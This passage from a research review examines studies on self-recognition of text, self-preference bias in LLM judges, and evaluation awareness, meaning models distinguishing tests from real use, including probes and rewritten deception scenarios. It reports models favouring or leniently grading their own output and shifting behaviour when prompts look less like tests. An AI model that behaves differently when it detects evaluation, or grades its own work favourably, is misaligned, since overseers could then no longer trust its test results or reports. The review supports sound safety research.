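Desai and colleagues found that leading models in late 2026 could name the lab behind a text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google about 98% of the time. A model that can do this and knows which lab built it should be able to recognize at least its own family's writing. The failures described above seem to contradict that.

Part of the explanation is that the models that failed date from 2025 or earlier. Those that Bai and colleagues tested couldn't name the source of a text either. Their test asked for an exact model, which is harder than naming a lab, but they saw no improvement in a small trial with model families.

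The rest of the explanation is that a text can contain information about its author that a model doesn't represent in its activations, or that it represents but doesn't use in its answer. Trained classifiers show that the text contains this information, and work on activations shows that some small models represent it, at least in part. The pair and single formats measure whether a model uses it, and models can fail to do so for several reasons.

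Models may avoid claiming authorship at all. GPT-5 never said "yes", which looks like a policy against making claims it can't verify, and such a policy would hide any ability it had to recognize its own text. In the study by Bai and colleagues, its written reasoning leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea."

Models may also have the wrong idea of their own style. A classifier learns from labelled samples of each author, but a language model finishes most of its training before it has published anything, so it has to rely on what it has read by and about earlier models. For example, when Barkhordar and Thapa asked GPT-5.3-Codex which of two programs Claude Opus 4.6 had written, it was right only 7.8% of the time. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the judge could tell the two styles apart but usually matched them to the wrong models.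 It attributed the program with a docstring to Claude. This would have been right for Claude Haiku 4.5, which included a docstring in 98% of its programs, but Opus 4.6 included one in only 7 of 257. The judge may have been applying a stereotype of Claude, or attributing the more polished program to the model it rated higher.

High scores at naming the author also need checking. In an early version of that experiment, the prompt listed the two authors in the same order as their programs, so a judge could simply have matched the first name to the first program. The judges scored between 86% and 99% in eight of ten runs. In the other two, they scored 20% and 31%, as if they had matched the names the wrong way round. After the researchers randomized the order of the names independently of the order of the programs, no judge scored above 82%.

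The newest models may be better at picking out their own text, but none of the self-recognition studies above tested a model released in 2026 on its own writing. The closest evidence, the lab-naming test by Desai and colleagues, suggests that Claude Opus 5.5 would do well against models from OpenAI or Google but badly against Moonshot's Kimi K3, most of whose texts it attributes to Claude. Against another recent Claude model it might do no better than chance, because models almost never identified exact versions. Since Opus 5.5 was slightly better at recognizing OpenAI's and Google's writing than Anthropic's, success against other labs' models would look more like general knowledge of styles than knowledge of itself.

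## Self-preference: does a judge favour its own text because it recognizes it?

In most of these tests, models recognized their own writing poorly, and several claimed as their own whichever text they thought was better. It is therefore surprising that recognition has been a leading explanation for self-preference since 2024, when Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own text because they know it is theirs. A judge may also favour its own text because that text is better, because it finds the wording most natural, or because the text contains a mistake that the judge repeats when judging. Hiding the author's name would not address any of these other possible causes.

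### Training a judge to recognize itself

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two datasets that include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized the same articles. Given two summaries of an article, each model then had to pick the one it had written and, in a separate prompt, the better one. Its score on each task was the probability it gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair. Averaging was necessary because swapping the order reversed Llama 2's choice in 89% of pairs and GPT-4's in 25%.

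If two judges agree about quality, their preferences for their own summaries over each other's should sum to 1. The sum was higher for every pair of models, so at least one judge in each pair favoured its own summaries. All three models favoured their own summaries most when the alternative was human-written, which may reflect a general preference for machine-written text.

To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the preference rose roughly linearly with it. The effect carried over from one dataset to the other. As controls, the researchers trained further copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. These copies fell on the same line, so preference rose and fell with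 recognition even in models that weren't trained to recognize their own summaries.

The experiment shows that the two answers are linked, but this link could arise in two ways without recognition causing preference. First, the prompts are nearly identical and both ask for "1" or "2", so a model that has learned to choose its own summary may keep choosing it when the question changes. Second, a judge may answer both questions by picking the summary it judges to be better. Recognition and preference would then be correlated, in the control copies too, even if the judge could not tell which summary was its own.

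Panickssery and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that training had improved the models' summaries, because judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training. But this doesn't show whether a judge's opinion of a summary affects whether it claims to have written it. The researchers say their results support the causal hypothesis but do not fully validate it. They also limit the hypothesis to models as a whole, proposing that better recognition leads to stronger self-preference. They do not claim to have shown that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognized that summary.

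### Better answers and harder questions

A judge that writes the best answers should prefer them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from US physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above its rivals' 99.4% of the time, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first by a wide margin.

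Ansari and colleagues tried to separate bias from merit by comparing the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so by 2.94 places and Opus by 0.97. The Opus figure is low partly because the other judges already placed its answers about second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place. The comparison controls for an answer's quality, but not for a judge's preference for features that its own answers have.

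Another way to rule out merit as the explanation is to look only at questions where the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right, so that picking its own answer is an error. But these questions are hard for the judge, so it may be choosing almost at random. As a baseline, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, kept the rival's better answer and replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one by another model. If a judge gives its own wrong answers a 50% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers 45%, only the five-point difference can be self-preference.

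They reran four earlier studies this way, including the one on news summaries. The table shows some of the results as the average probability that the judge gave to the inferior answer. MATH-500 and MMLU are sets of exam-style questions, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension.

| Judge and test | Its own inferior answer | Another model's inferior answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
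| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues report that judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and that half of the experiments lose statistical significance once it is corrected for. The 89.6% matches a plain average of the percentage reductions over 50 combinations of judge and test, excluding the news summaries, so it doesn't mean that each judge keeps about a tenth of its bias. A judge whose measured self-preference falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that keep a clear bias. Llama 3.3 70B kept more than a third of its bias on MMLU, and larger models often kept more than smaller ones.

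The reversal on news summaries matters most for the recognition hypothesis, because Panickssery and colleagues first found support for the hypothesis in news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than an inferior one of their own. This evidence is fairly weak, since another model, GPT-5, labelled the summaries as inferior, and there were only 59 to 173 such summaries for each judge and dataset.

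The baseline can also subtract real bias, if some of the substitute answers came from models closely related to the judge and the judge favours those as well. But the remaining difference includes anything the judge favours about its own text, whether or not it recognizes the text as its own. This difference does not seem to come just from the judge agreeing with its own mistakes, because the results were similar when the substitute had to give the same wrong answer.

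Models also do not always favour themselves. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models' answers only with answers that two other models had scored as equally good. Eight of the 20 favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in both presentation orders in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42% for other models' answers.

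Yang and colleagues say that subtracting this baseline removes general preferences for a style or length, but that doesn't follow from how the baseline is calculated. It counts every pair of answers written by others in both directions, so it should equal half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer when the order changes. Subtracting it therefore corrects for judges that choose by position. A judge that prefers short answers but writes long ones would still appear biased against itself, which could explain Sonnet's result.

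### Familiar wording

Judges may favour text that is easy for them to predict. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th of the text's *n* tokens, given the tokens before it. Predictable text has low perplexity, and a model's own text is usually more predictable to it than other text.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used conversations and votes from Chatbot Arena. When voters preferred GPT-4's answer to a rival's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the rival's, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight judges tested. But voters preferred the rival in only 278 of 2,238 cases, and many of those may have been close calls or unusual votes that any judge would get wrong.

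Wataoka and colleagues then compared judges' choices at the same gap in perplexity. Four of the six open models in this test chose a text about equally often whether they or another model had written it. The researchers conclude that judges favour their own text because it is familiar. They couldn't test this on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its perplexities weren't available. Familiarity alone also can't be sufficient, because one of the models, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured predictable text more strongly than the human voters did, yet showed no preference for its own answers.

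In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) assessed text by members of all four, but never text they had written themselves. Text still received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges.

Estimates of self-preference depend heavily on the method. Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family and found that Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 points. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen's judge appear to have a bias of 16 points and Yi's none, but only because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

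The judge assigned tokens of same-family text about twice the probability of tokens of other text. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained significant. They treat this result as descriptive, not as proof that familiarity causes the bias.

The familiarity and recognition explanations overlap, since a model could recognize its own text by its low perplexity, just as it could by its wordiness. A judge might also mistake a related model's text for its own. But if judges favour predictable text just as much when someone else wrote it, recognition can explain this only if they mistake a lot of other text for their own. It is simpler to suppose that they favour text because it is predictable.

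### Two changed words and a full paraphrase

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce the bias by making answers harder to recognize. Models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. When the wrong answer was the judge's own, judges that identified it as theirs also tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

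Next, another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Recognition fell, and judges chose their own wrong answers less often. For example, when its own answer was wrong, Mistral Small picked the correct one 26.8% of the time before the swaps and 33.5% after. Kimi K2 rose from 28.8% to 32.2%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers over 500 examples. The swaps affected judges much more when the answer was their own than when it wasn't.

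Recognition and familiarity both predict this result. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of swapping in synonyms from research on AI-text detection, where small changes to a text lower its probability most for the model that wrote it. A synonym would therefore make an answer less predictable, especially to its author. A judge that prefers predictable text would then lose some of its preference for its own answers, even if it had never recognized them as its own.

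Mistral Small's preference for its own answers is also hard to explain by recognition. Before the swap, the model identified its own answer in only 8% of all pairs but preferred its own answer in 73% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

Recognition and self-preference both rose when Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Substituting two synonyms had lowered both measures, so removing all differences of style should have lowered them further.

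Their explanation is that, once style is removed, the judge relies on which answer it agrees with. A judge that chose option B when it answered the question would probably still choose B when judging, so it can correctly identify its own answer by picking the one that says B. Recognition scores can therefore rise even without stylistic evidence of authorship. In this case, the judge's agreement with the answer raises both recognition and self-preference scores, without either having to cause the other.

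If this is right, part of the bias does not depend on who wrote the answer, and rewording the answer will not remove it. A judge that has misunderstood a passage would also favour another author's answer if it contained the same misunderstanding.

But the judge already believed its own answer before the paraphrase, so agreement explains why some bias remains but not why it grew. Either something in the rival's original wording must have helped the rival, or the paraphrase must have weakened its argument. The second is quite possible, because a judge that had got the question wrong was restating the case for the right answer. The human quality check covered the synonym swaps, not the paraphrases, so it can't rule this out.

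Mahbub and Feng tested wording against belief by swapping the reasons, so that the judge's chosen option came with a reason written by the rival and the rival's option came with one written by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the option they had originally rejected when the reason for it was in their own words, while the two weaker models stayed with their original option. So wording has its own effect in stronger models, whether through recognition or familiarity. Claude Haiku's preference for its own programs likewise disappeared when the code was normalized.

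Repeated mistakes may also explain the most extreme result in this literature. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs met specific tests and checked the verdicts by computer. GPT-5 judged that its own programs had passed 38% of the tests they had failed, compared with 1.9% for programs by unrelated models.

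Part of the gap exists because models that program well make subtler mistakes, which are harder to spot. But the gap remained when Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and another model had failed. GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to overlook its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This could be favouritism, but GPT-5 could equally have misread the problem in the same way when writing the program and when judging it, while Claude failed the test for a different reason.

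### Telling the judge who wrote it

In a small experiment, Panickssery and colleagues labelled summaries with their sources, either correctly or with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. The labels had no clear effect on preferences between CNN/DailyMail summaries, or on Llama 2's preferences.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ran a larger test in which models wrote no prose. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences about events, characters, settings and style. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since every model chose from the same sentences, a judge could not recognize its own selections by their wording. The selections still differed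 enough between models that a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher than other models', but much of this difference reflected the selections' quality. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. After adjusting for quality and for how strict each judge was, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. The average fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

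So blind self-preference disappeared on average, though not necessarily for each judge. When the analysis let the bias differ between judges, its standard deviation was roughly half a point, with some judges above zero and some below.

The researchers then matched selections that a judge had scored about equally, and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or by "another language model". The label was true half the time. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, and who had actually chosen it made no detectable difference. Most judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's.

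The effect extends beyond story elements. When the same judges scored 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Even a false belief about authorship is therefore enough to bias a judge. Chae and colleagues take the two experiments together as evidence for the recognition hypothesis and against familiarity. The evidence against familiarity is doubtful, because every judge read the same stock sentences, so familiarity in the sense of perplexity had little chance to affect the scores. The label also suggests that the judge has already considered these elements and found them the most useful, so the judge might score them higher to be consistent with itself or because it trusts its earlier choice.

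The medical study found no such effect. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model behind each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. One likely reason is that a name works as a self-label only if the judge recognizes it as its own, and GPT-5 had called its own name fake when it appeared in a list. The label "Your own selection" doesn't require the judge to recognize a name. The medical judges could also compare all eight answers, while the judges of story elements scored one selection at a time and so had less information besides the label.

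### Where recognition is needed

The label effect is the only part of self-preference that clearly requires a judge to regard a text as its own. It matters in practice when a system tells a model that it is reviewing its own draft. Judges give extra support to text from their own model family even when they never see their own writing. A judge can also repeat a mistake without knowing it made it before, or prefer a certain style without recognizing the text as its own. Together, these other causes can produce a sizeable bias in an ordinary blind evaluation, so hiding the authors' names may not remove it.

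It is harder to tell whether recognition adds to self-preference in blind evaluation. The most direct evidence comes from Pombal and colleagues, who showed nine open-weight judges their own outputs and asked whether they had written each one. Judges were 1.88 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own programs as in unrelated models' programs when they answered yes, and 0.72 times as likely when they answered no. In a test of following instructions, the two ratios were close, at 1.16 and 1.09.

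The difference on programs is what we would expect if recognition caused the bias in individual cases, but a judge may both identify a program as its own and pass it because it rates the program as good. Length could also affect both decisions. Across all the judges in that study, there was no excess leniency towards the shortest quarter of their own programs, while for the longest quarter the ratio was above five. Models also tend to identify longer programs as their own. To isolate recognition, researchers would have to compare programs of the same length and apparent quality that a judge sometimes identifies as its own and sometimes does not, and see whether its leniency changes with that answer.

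## Evaluation awareness: do models detect a test, or the look of a benchmark?

A question about evaluation awareness has a right answer, unlike a choice between two equally good texts, because a transcript either came from a test or it didn't. But many benchmark questions have lettered options and careful punctuation, while people who type into a chatbot often use neither. A model that correctly tells tests from real conversations may recognize that someone is testing a model, or it may only know what a benchmark looks like.

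### The first two benchmarks

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset in *Me, Myself, and AI*. The dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories about what models know of themselves and their circumstances. One part gives a model 400 short prompts, half from tests and half from deployment, and the model must say which source is more likely for each. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* quotes a prompt in which a user writes "could you write me a lecture about Critical path method (CPM)?"

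The missing capital letter is fair evidence that a person typed the prompt quickly, but a model can use it without knowing anything about how companies test models. Small open models still perform poorly on the task. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) asked 11 of them to classify the 400 prompts. Accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 77%, where guessing would score 50%. In the Gemma 2 family, the smallest model scored 77% and the largest 51%.

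*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 whole transcripts from 61 sources, including public benchmarks, conversations with real users and the logs of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps). Li and colleagues report that the AUROC across nine leading models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. Devbunova puts the human AUROC at about 0.92. The gap between people and models was narrower on chat transcripts, where Nayan and colleagues list people at 0.82 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.79.

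Needham and colleagues also asked models what each evaluation was meant to test, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the models did far better than chance. This task is easier than it sounds, because the question presupposes that the transcript is a test, and any reader can see the purpose of a transcript full of requests for dangerous chemistry.

The wording of the main question matters more. Needham and colleagues chose five versions from a pool of 28, based on cost and how well they worked with GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues later dropped one because it assumed that real use always involves a human user, although companies also send models automated requests. A question they use contrasts "real users" with conversations that are "automated for the purposes of evaluating the LLM". Both wordings prompt a model to look for a person behind the messages. A model that detects that the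 "user" messages are machine-written then has a reason to answer "evaluation", whatever it knows about tests.

It is harder to say how much machine-written prose contributed to the scores. Needham and colleagues sorted the reasons models gave for their answers. Singh and Chaudhary adopt this scheme and describe four types of reason, which are the format of the task, synthetic inputs, memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about the purpose of the request. "Synthetic inputs" means invented content, such as a mock website or oversimplified names in code. Either a person or a model can invent such content, so this category doesn't isolate the detection of machine-written text.

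When Li and colleagues reused the collection, they kept only its chats from real users and some samples from a research agent, and they gathered new deployment transcripts. This makes the deployment transcripts more authentic, but a language model may still have written the user's messages in some of the tests.

### Whose replies are in the transcript

The newer collection has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from deployment. Twelve models judged them, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

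Li and colleagues then checked whether the verdict depends on which model wrote the replies. Six models judged one another's transcripts, all from real use. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, and the identity of the replying model explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. A deployment set with many Claude replies will therefore look easier to tell from tests than one with many Gemini replies.

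The model under test wrote the replies in the test transcripts, while several models wrote those in the deployment transcripts. A judge that recognized its own style could use this difference to tell the two sets apart. Li and colleagues found little sign of this, since judges gave their own family's deployment transcripts an average score of 0.498 and other families' 0.521.

They attribute the effect mainly to the style of the replies. But when they had the judge regenerate up to the last nine messages of each conversation, the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation. Either the earlier messages preserve enough of the style to have this effect, or people bring different tasks to different models. The correction Li and colleagues propose gives the adjusted score only a tenth of the weight, and the AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89 don't include that correction.

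Whether a model appears to detect a test can also depend on what it is asked. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction (a score of at most 0.05), but it scored above 0.89 on the same transcripts when asked about the interaction's origin. It apparently recognized where the transcripts came from and still took the tasks to have a practical purpose. Averaging the scores across such questions hides this difference.

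### Signals in the activations

In 2025, researchers began to look for evaluation awareness inside models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* built its most general linear probe from 203 questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation. The probe's direction is the average difference in Llama 3.3 70B's activations between each question with a "yes" and the same question with a "no". A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction.

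The researchers conclude that the linear probe isn't simply exploiting spurious correlations, but two crude rules can't establish that, because neither captures the phrasing or structure of an exam question. The probe also misclassified some deployment prompts as tests when they resembled benchmark maths problems. It probably wasn't just detecting machine-written text, because it classified most prompts in three of four deception datasets as tests but gave much more deployment-like scores to Alpaca, a set of instructions that an OpenAI model had generated.

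*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) extended the method to 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal grows with size as a power law. It measured the signal as the AUROC's distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a linear probe that sorts prompts the wrong way round also counts as a success. The researchers used each model's best layer, which gives larger models more chances of a high score because they have more layers. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, partly because their results looked anomalous. Manek tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. As size increased, the AUROC rose and fell in Qwen and declined steadily in Gemma 2, from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest.

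Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built the linear probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair describes the model as talking to a real user and the other describes it as talking to an AI evaluator, so benchmark layout can't separate them. In all six open models tested, the probe at the best layer distinguished real conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Layout may still have helped in that test, because the conversations and the benchmark prompts came from different datasets.

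The score hardly predicted whether a model would mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models random directions predicted this at least as well. In the Olmo models, the distinction was already present before training as an assistant, when a model has only learned to predict text. This is more consistent with a difference between kinds of text than with a model's knowledge of its own situation.

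### Crossing layout with purpose

Devbunova tested the layout explanation with a 2×2 design. She added casual tests and real requests in benchmark layout to the usual benchmark-style tests and casual real requests, then examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows the share of prompts that the linear probe labelled as tests. "Usual training" uses only the prompt types in the first and third rows, and "mixed training" uses all four.

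| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Usual training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening turns of MuTual dialogues | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests from ShareGPT | Real use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same kind of requests, rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

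Length can't explain the 94.5%, because Devbunova selected 1,076 user requests with the same spread of lengths as the benchmark questions. Before this selection, the median length was 248 characters for the questions and 113 for the requests. She also removed answers that the rewriting model, DeepSeek-V3, had added by mistake. Before she removed them, the linear probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice questions as tests. The results were nearly the same at every layer she reports.

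DeepSeek also rewrote the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout, and the linear probe labelled almost none of these as tests. Since DeepSeek wrote both versions, machine authorship wasn't enough to change the label either. In her data, the probe therefore appears to respond to layout rather than prose style.

These results don't rule out that machine-written prose sometimes matters. In the usual training data, people wrote both the benchmark questions and the requests, so distinguishing human from machine writing would not have helped the linear probe tell them apart.

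### What the repaired linear probe may have learned

Devbunova interprets the drop from 94.5% to 7.2% as a sign that the model represents purpose separately from layout, but a less interesting explanation is also consistent with the datasets.

MuTual tests reasoning by having a model choose the right continuation of a dialogue. Devbunova kept only the opening turn, so nothing in the prompt makes it a test. She calls this an approximation. A linear probe that labels every such line as a test must be using something other than the line's purpose, perhaps the style of MuTual's dialogues.

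All the prompts labelled "real use" came from ShareGPT, in their original form or rewritten, so the linear probe could have learned to recognize the topics of ShareGPT requests and label everything else a test. The held-out prompts used to measure its accuracy came from the same four groups, so this would have worked on them too.

Among the prompts with a benchmark layout, people wrote the tests and DeepSeek wrote the supposed real requests. A linear probe could therefore also have separated them by detecting machine-written text, which here would be a sign of real use. Researchers usually worry about the reverse, that machine-written text is a sign of a test.

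Her own additional check supports these doubts. She applied the linear probe to the 920 prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models. The probe labelled none of them as tests after either kind of training. A probe that detected tests in general should have caught at least some of them, although a harmful request can also look like something a real user would send.

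### Thirty-seven open models

Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to classify 500 chat transcripts from the collection by Needham and colleagues. Of these models, 24 did significantly better than chance, and Qwen3 14B did best, with an AUROC of 0.714. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Training models to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, but letting Qwen3 models reason first made no reliable difference.

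They then gave 32 models Devbunova's crossed prompts. The best AUROC, 0.622, came from Gemma 3 1B Instruct, not the model that scored 0.714 on the earlier test. Gemma 3 1B Instruct is one of the smallest models in the study, and its accuracy at the standard cut-off was only 42%. Across models, scores on the two tests were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.18). The next table gives a fairer comparison, using the same models on both tests.

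| Model | AUROC on chat transcripts | AUROC on crossed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3 4B, without reasoning | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B classified nearly every prompt with a benchmark layout as a test. They correctly classified more than 90% of the real benchmark questions but misclassified almost all the requests rewritten in that layout.

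The flaws in the crossed data affect these results as well. A model that classifies a stray line of MuTual dialogue as real use answers sensibly, but the scoring counts this as an error. The fall to chance is good evidence that these models rely on layout, but weaker evidence that they have no other knowledge of tests, because the data contain few other cues.

### Rewrites and surviving signals

Nayan and colleagues also altered the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. In the mildest condition, a language model reworded each prompt neutrally. Accuracy fell significantly for 13 of 36 models and rose for others. Such a change should hardly affect the accuracy of a model that understood a prompt's purpose. The rewording may also have removed a cue, the traces of hurried typing in real users' prompts.

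Other conditions keep the original prompt and add instructions around it. In one, the model is told to answer in a fixed format. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for this condition. Gemma 3 12B Instruct gains 6.5 points in one set and loses 8.2 in the other.

In another condition, the researchers told the model that it was "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation". Gemma 2 9B Instruct then answered "test" much more often, classifying 27.5 percentage points more of the test prompts correctly and 57 points fewer of the deployment prompts. Answering "test" is reasonable after such a message, but the researchers kept the original labels and counted the change as a loss of accuracy.

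A linear probe trained on Gemma 2 9B Instruct's activations for the original prompts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.996. After the additions, the probe's AUROC was still at least 0.98, even in a condition where the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the changes destroy the answer but not the model's representation of the two groups.

This result comes from one model. The additions also left the original prompts intact, so any feature that separated them before could still do so. The researchers built a linear probe for the same model from separate questions about testing, and it scored only 0.707 on the original prompts. Much of the near-perfect score may therefore come from features particular to this dataset.

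They also tried to show that models use the signal. When they pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along the learned direction at three layers, its AUROC on the chat transcripts fell from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random direction left it at 0.685. But pushing the opposite way lowered the AUROC about as much with a random direction (to 0.608) as with the learned one (to 0.601), so that drop had little to do with evaluation awareness.

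### From noticing to behaving

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models behave differently when a prompt looks less like a test. The researchers used 371 role-playing scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more natural versions of each, and the researchers kept the one that the 2025 linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored as most like real use. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points, and honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

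So the models behaved better when the prompt looked less like a test, the opposite of the usual worry. But the rewriting could also change the task. In the example Xiong and colleagues give, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, while in the new version a user asks for help spreading them. A model may play a dishonest character in the first case and refuse to help a dishonest person in the second without detecting a test in either. Even after the rewriting, the linear probe scored only 26% of the scenarios as real use.

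Nayan and colleagues changed only the framing of 200 harmful requests. Across 35 models, compliance fell by 5.8 points when the prompt described the situation as real, and by 4.8 points when it said that a grader would assess the answer. If models were more careful during tests, describing the situation as real should have raised compliance. The models that were best at recognizing tests in the chat transcripts also changed their behaviour least under these framings, with a correlation of −0.79. This was the only significant correlation among the 15 pairs of measures tested.

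### The same results under the three views

On the baseline view, only performance beyond what layout explains counts as evidence of evaluation awareness. If benchmark layout is equally common among tests and real requests, a model that judges by layout alone scores an AUROC of 0.5. Most of the open models score little or no higher than that on the crossed prompts. This interpretation depends on the labels, however, and two of the four groups are stand-ins.

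The shortcut view explains the most, since it predicts both the 94.5% figure and the drop to chance by Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also gives a reason to distrust the repaired linear probe, which may now rely on a different shortcut. A model could still have evaluation awareness but answer from layout when layout is the easiest cue in the data.

A defender of the inclusive view can reply that layout is good evidence of a test. People seldom send a chatbot a question with four lettered options, and a researcher had the rewritten requests made for an experiment, so "test" is a defensible answer. Ordinary maths requests that a linear probe labels as tests are a better counterexample, though the probe's output isn't the model's own judgement. Some tests would also remain recognizable in any format because, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out, they involve high-stakes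 tasks that models probably don't yet face in deployment.

### Why leading models may differ

Neither Devbunova nor Nayan and colleagues gave the crossed prompts to a leading closed model, and there are grounds to expect a different result from one. Singh and Chaudhary sorted the reasons that six small open models gave for their verdicts. For models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or synthetic inputs. For models near 12 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% involved reasoning about purpose or memory of a benchmark.

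Stated reasons can be unreliable, but Singh and Chaudhary also edited the prompts to remove test-like wording. This changed the verdict on 59.5% of prompts for Phi-3 Mini, which has under 5 billion parameters, and on 40.5% for Gemma 3 12B. The larger model evidently had other cues besides the removed wording.

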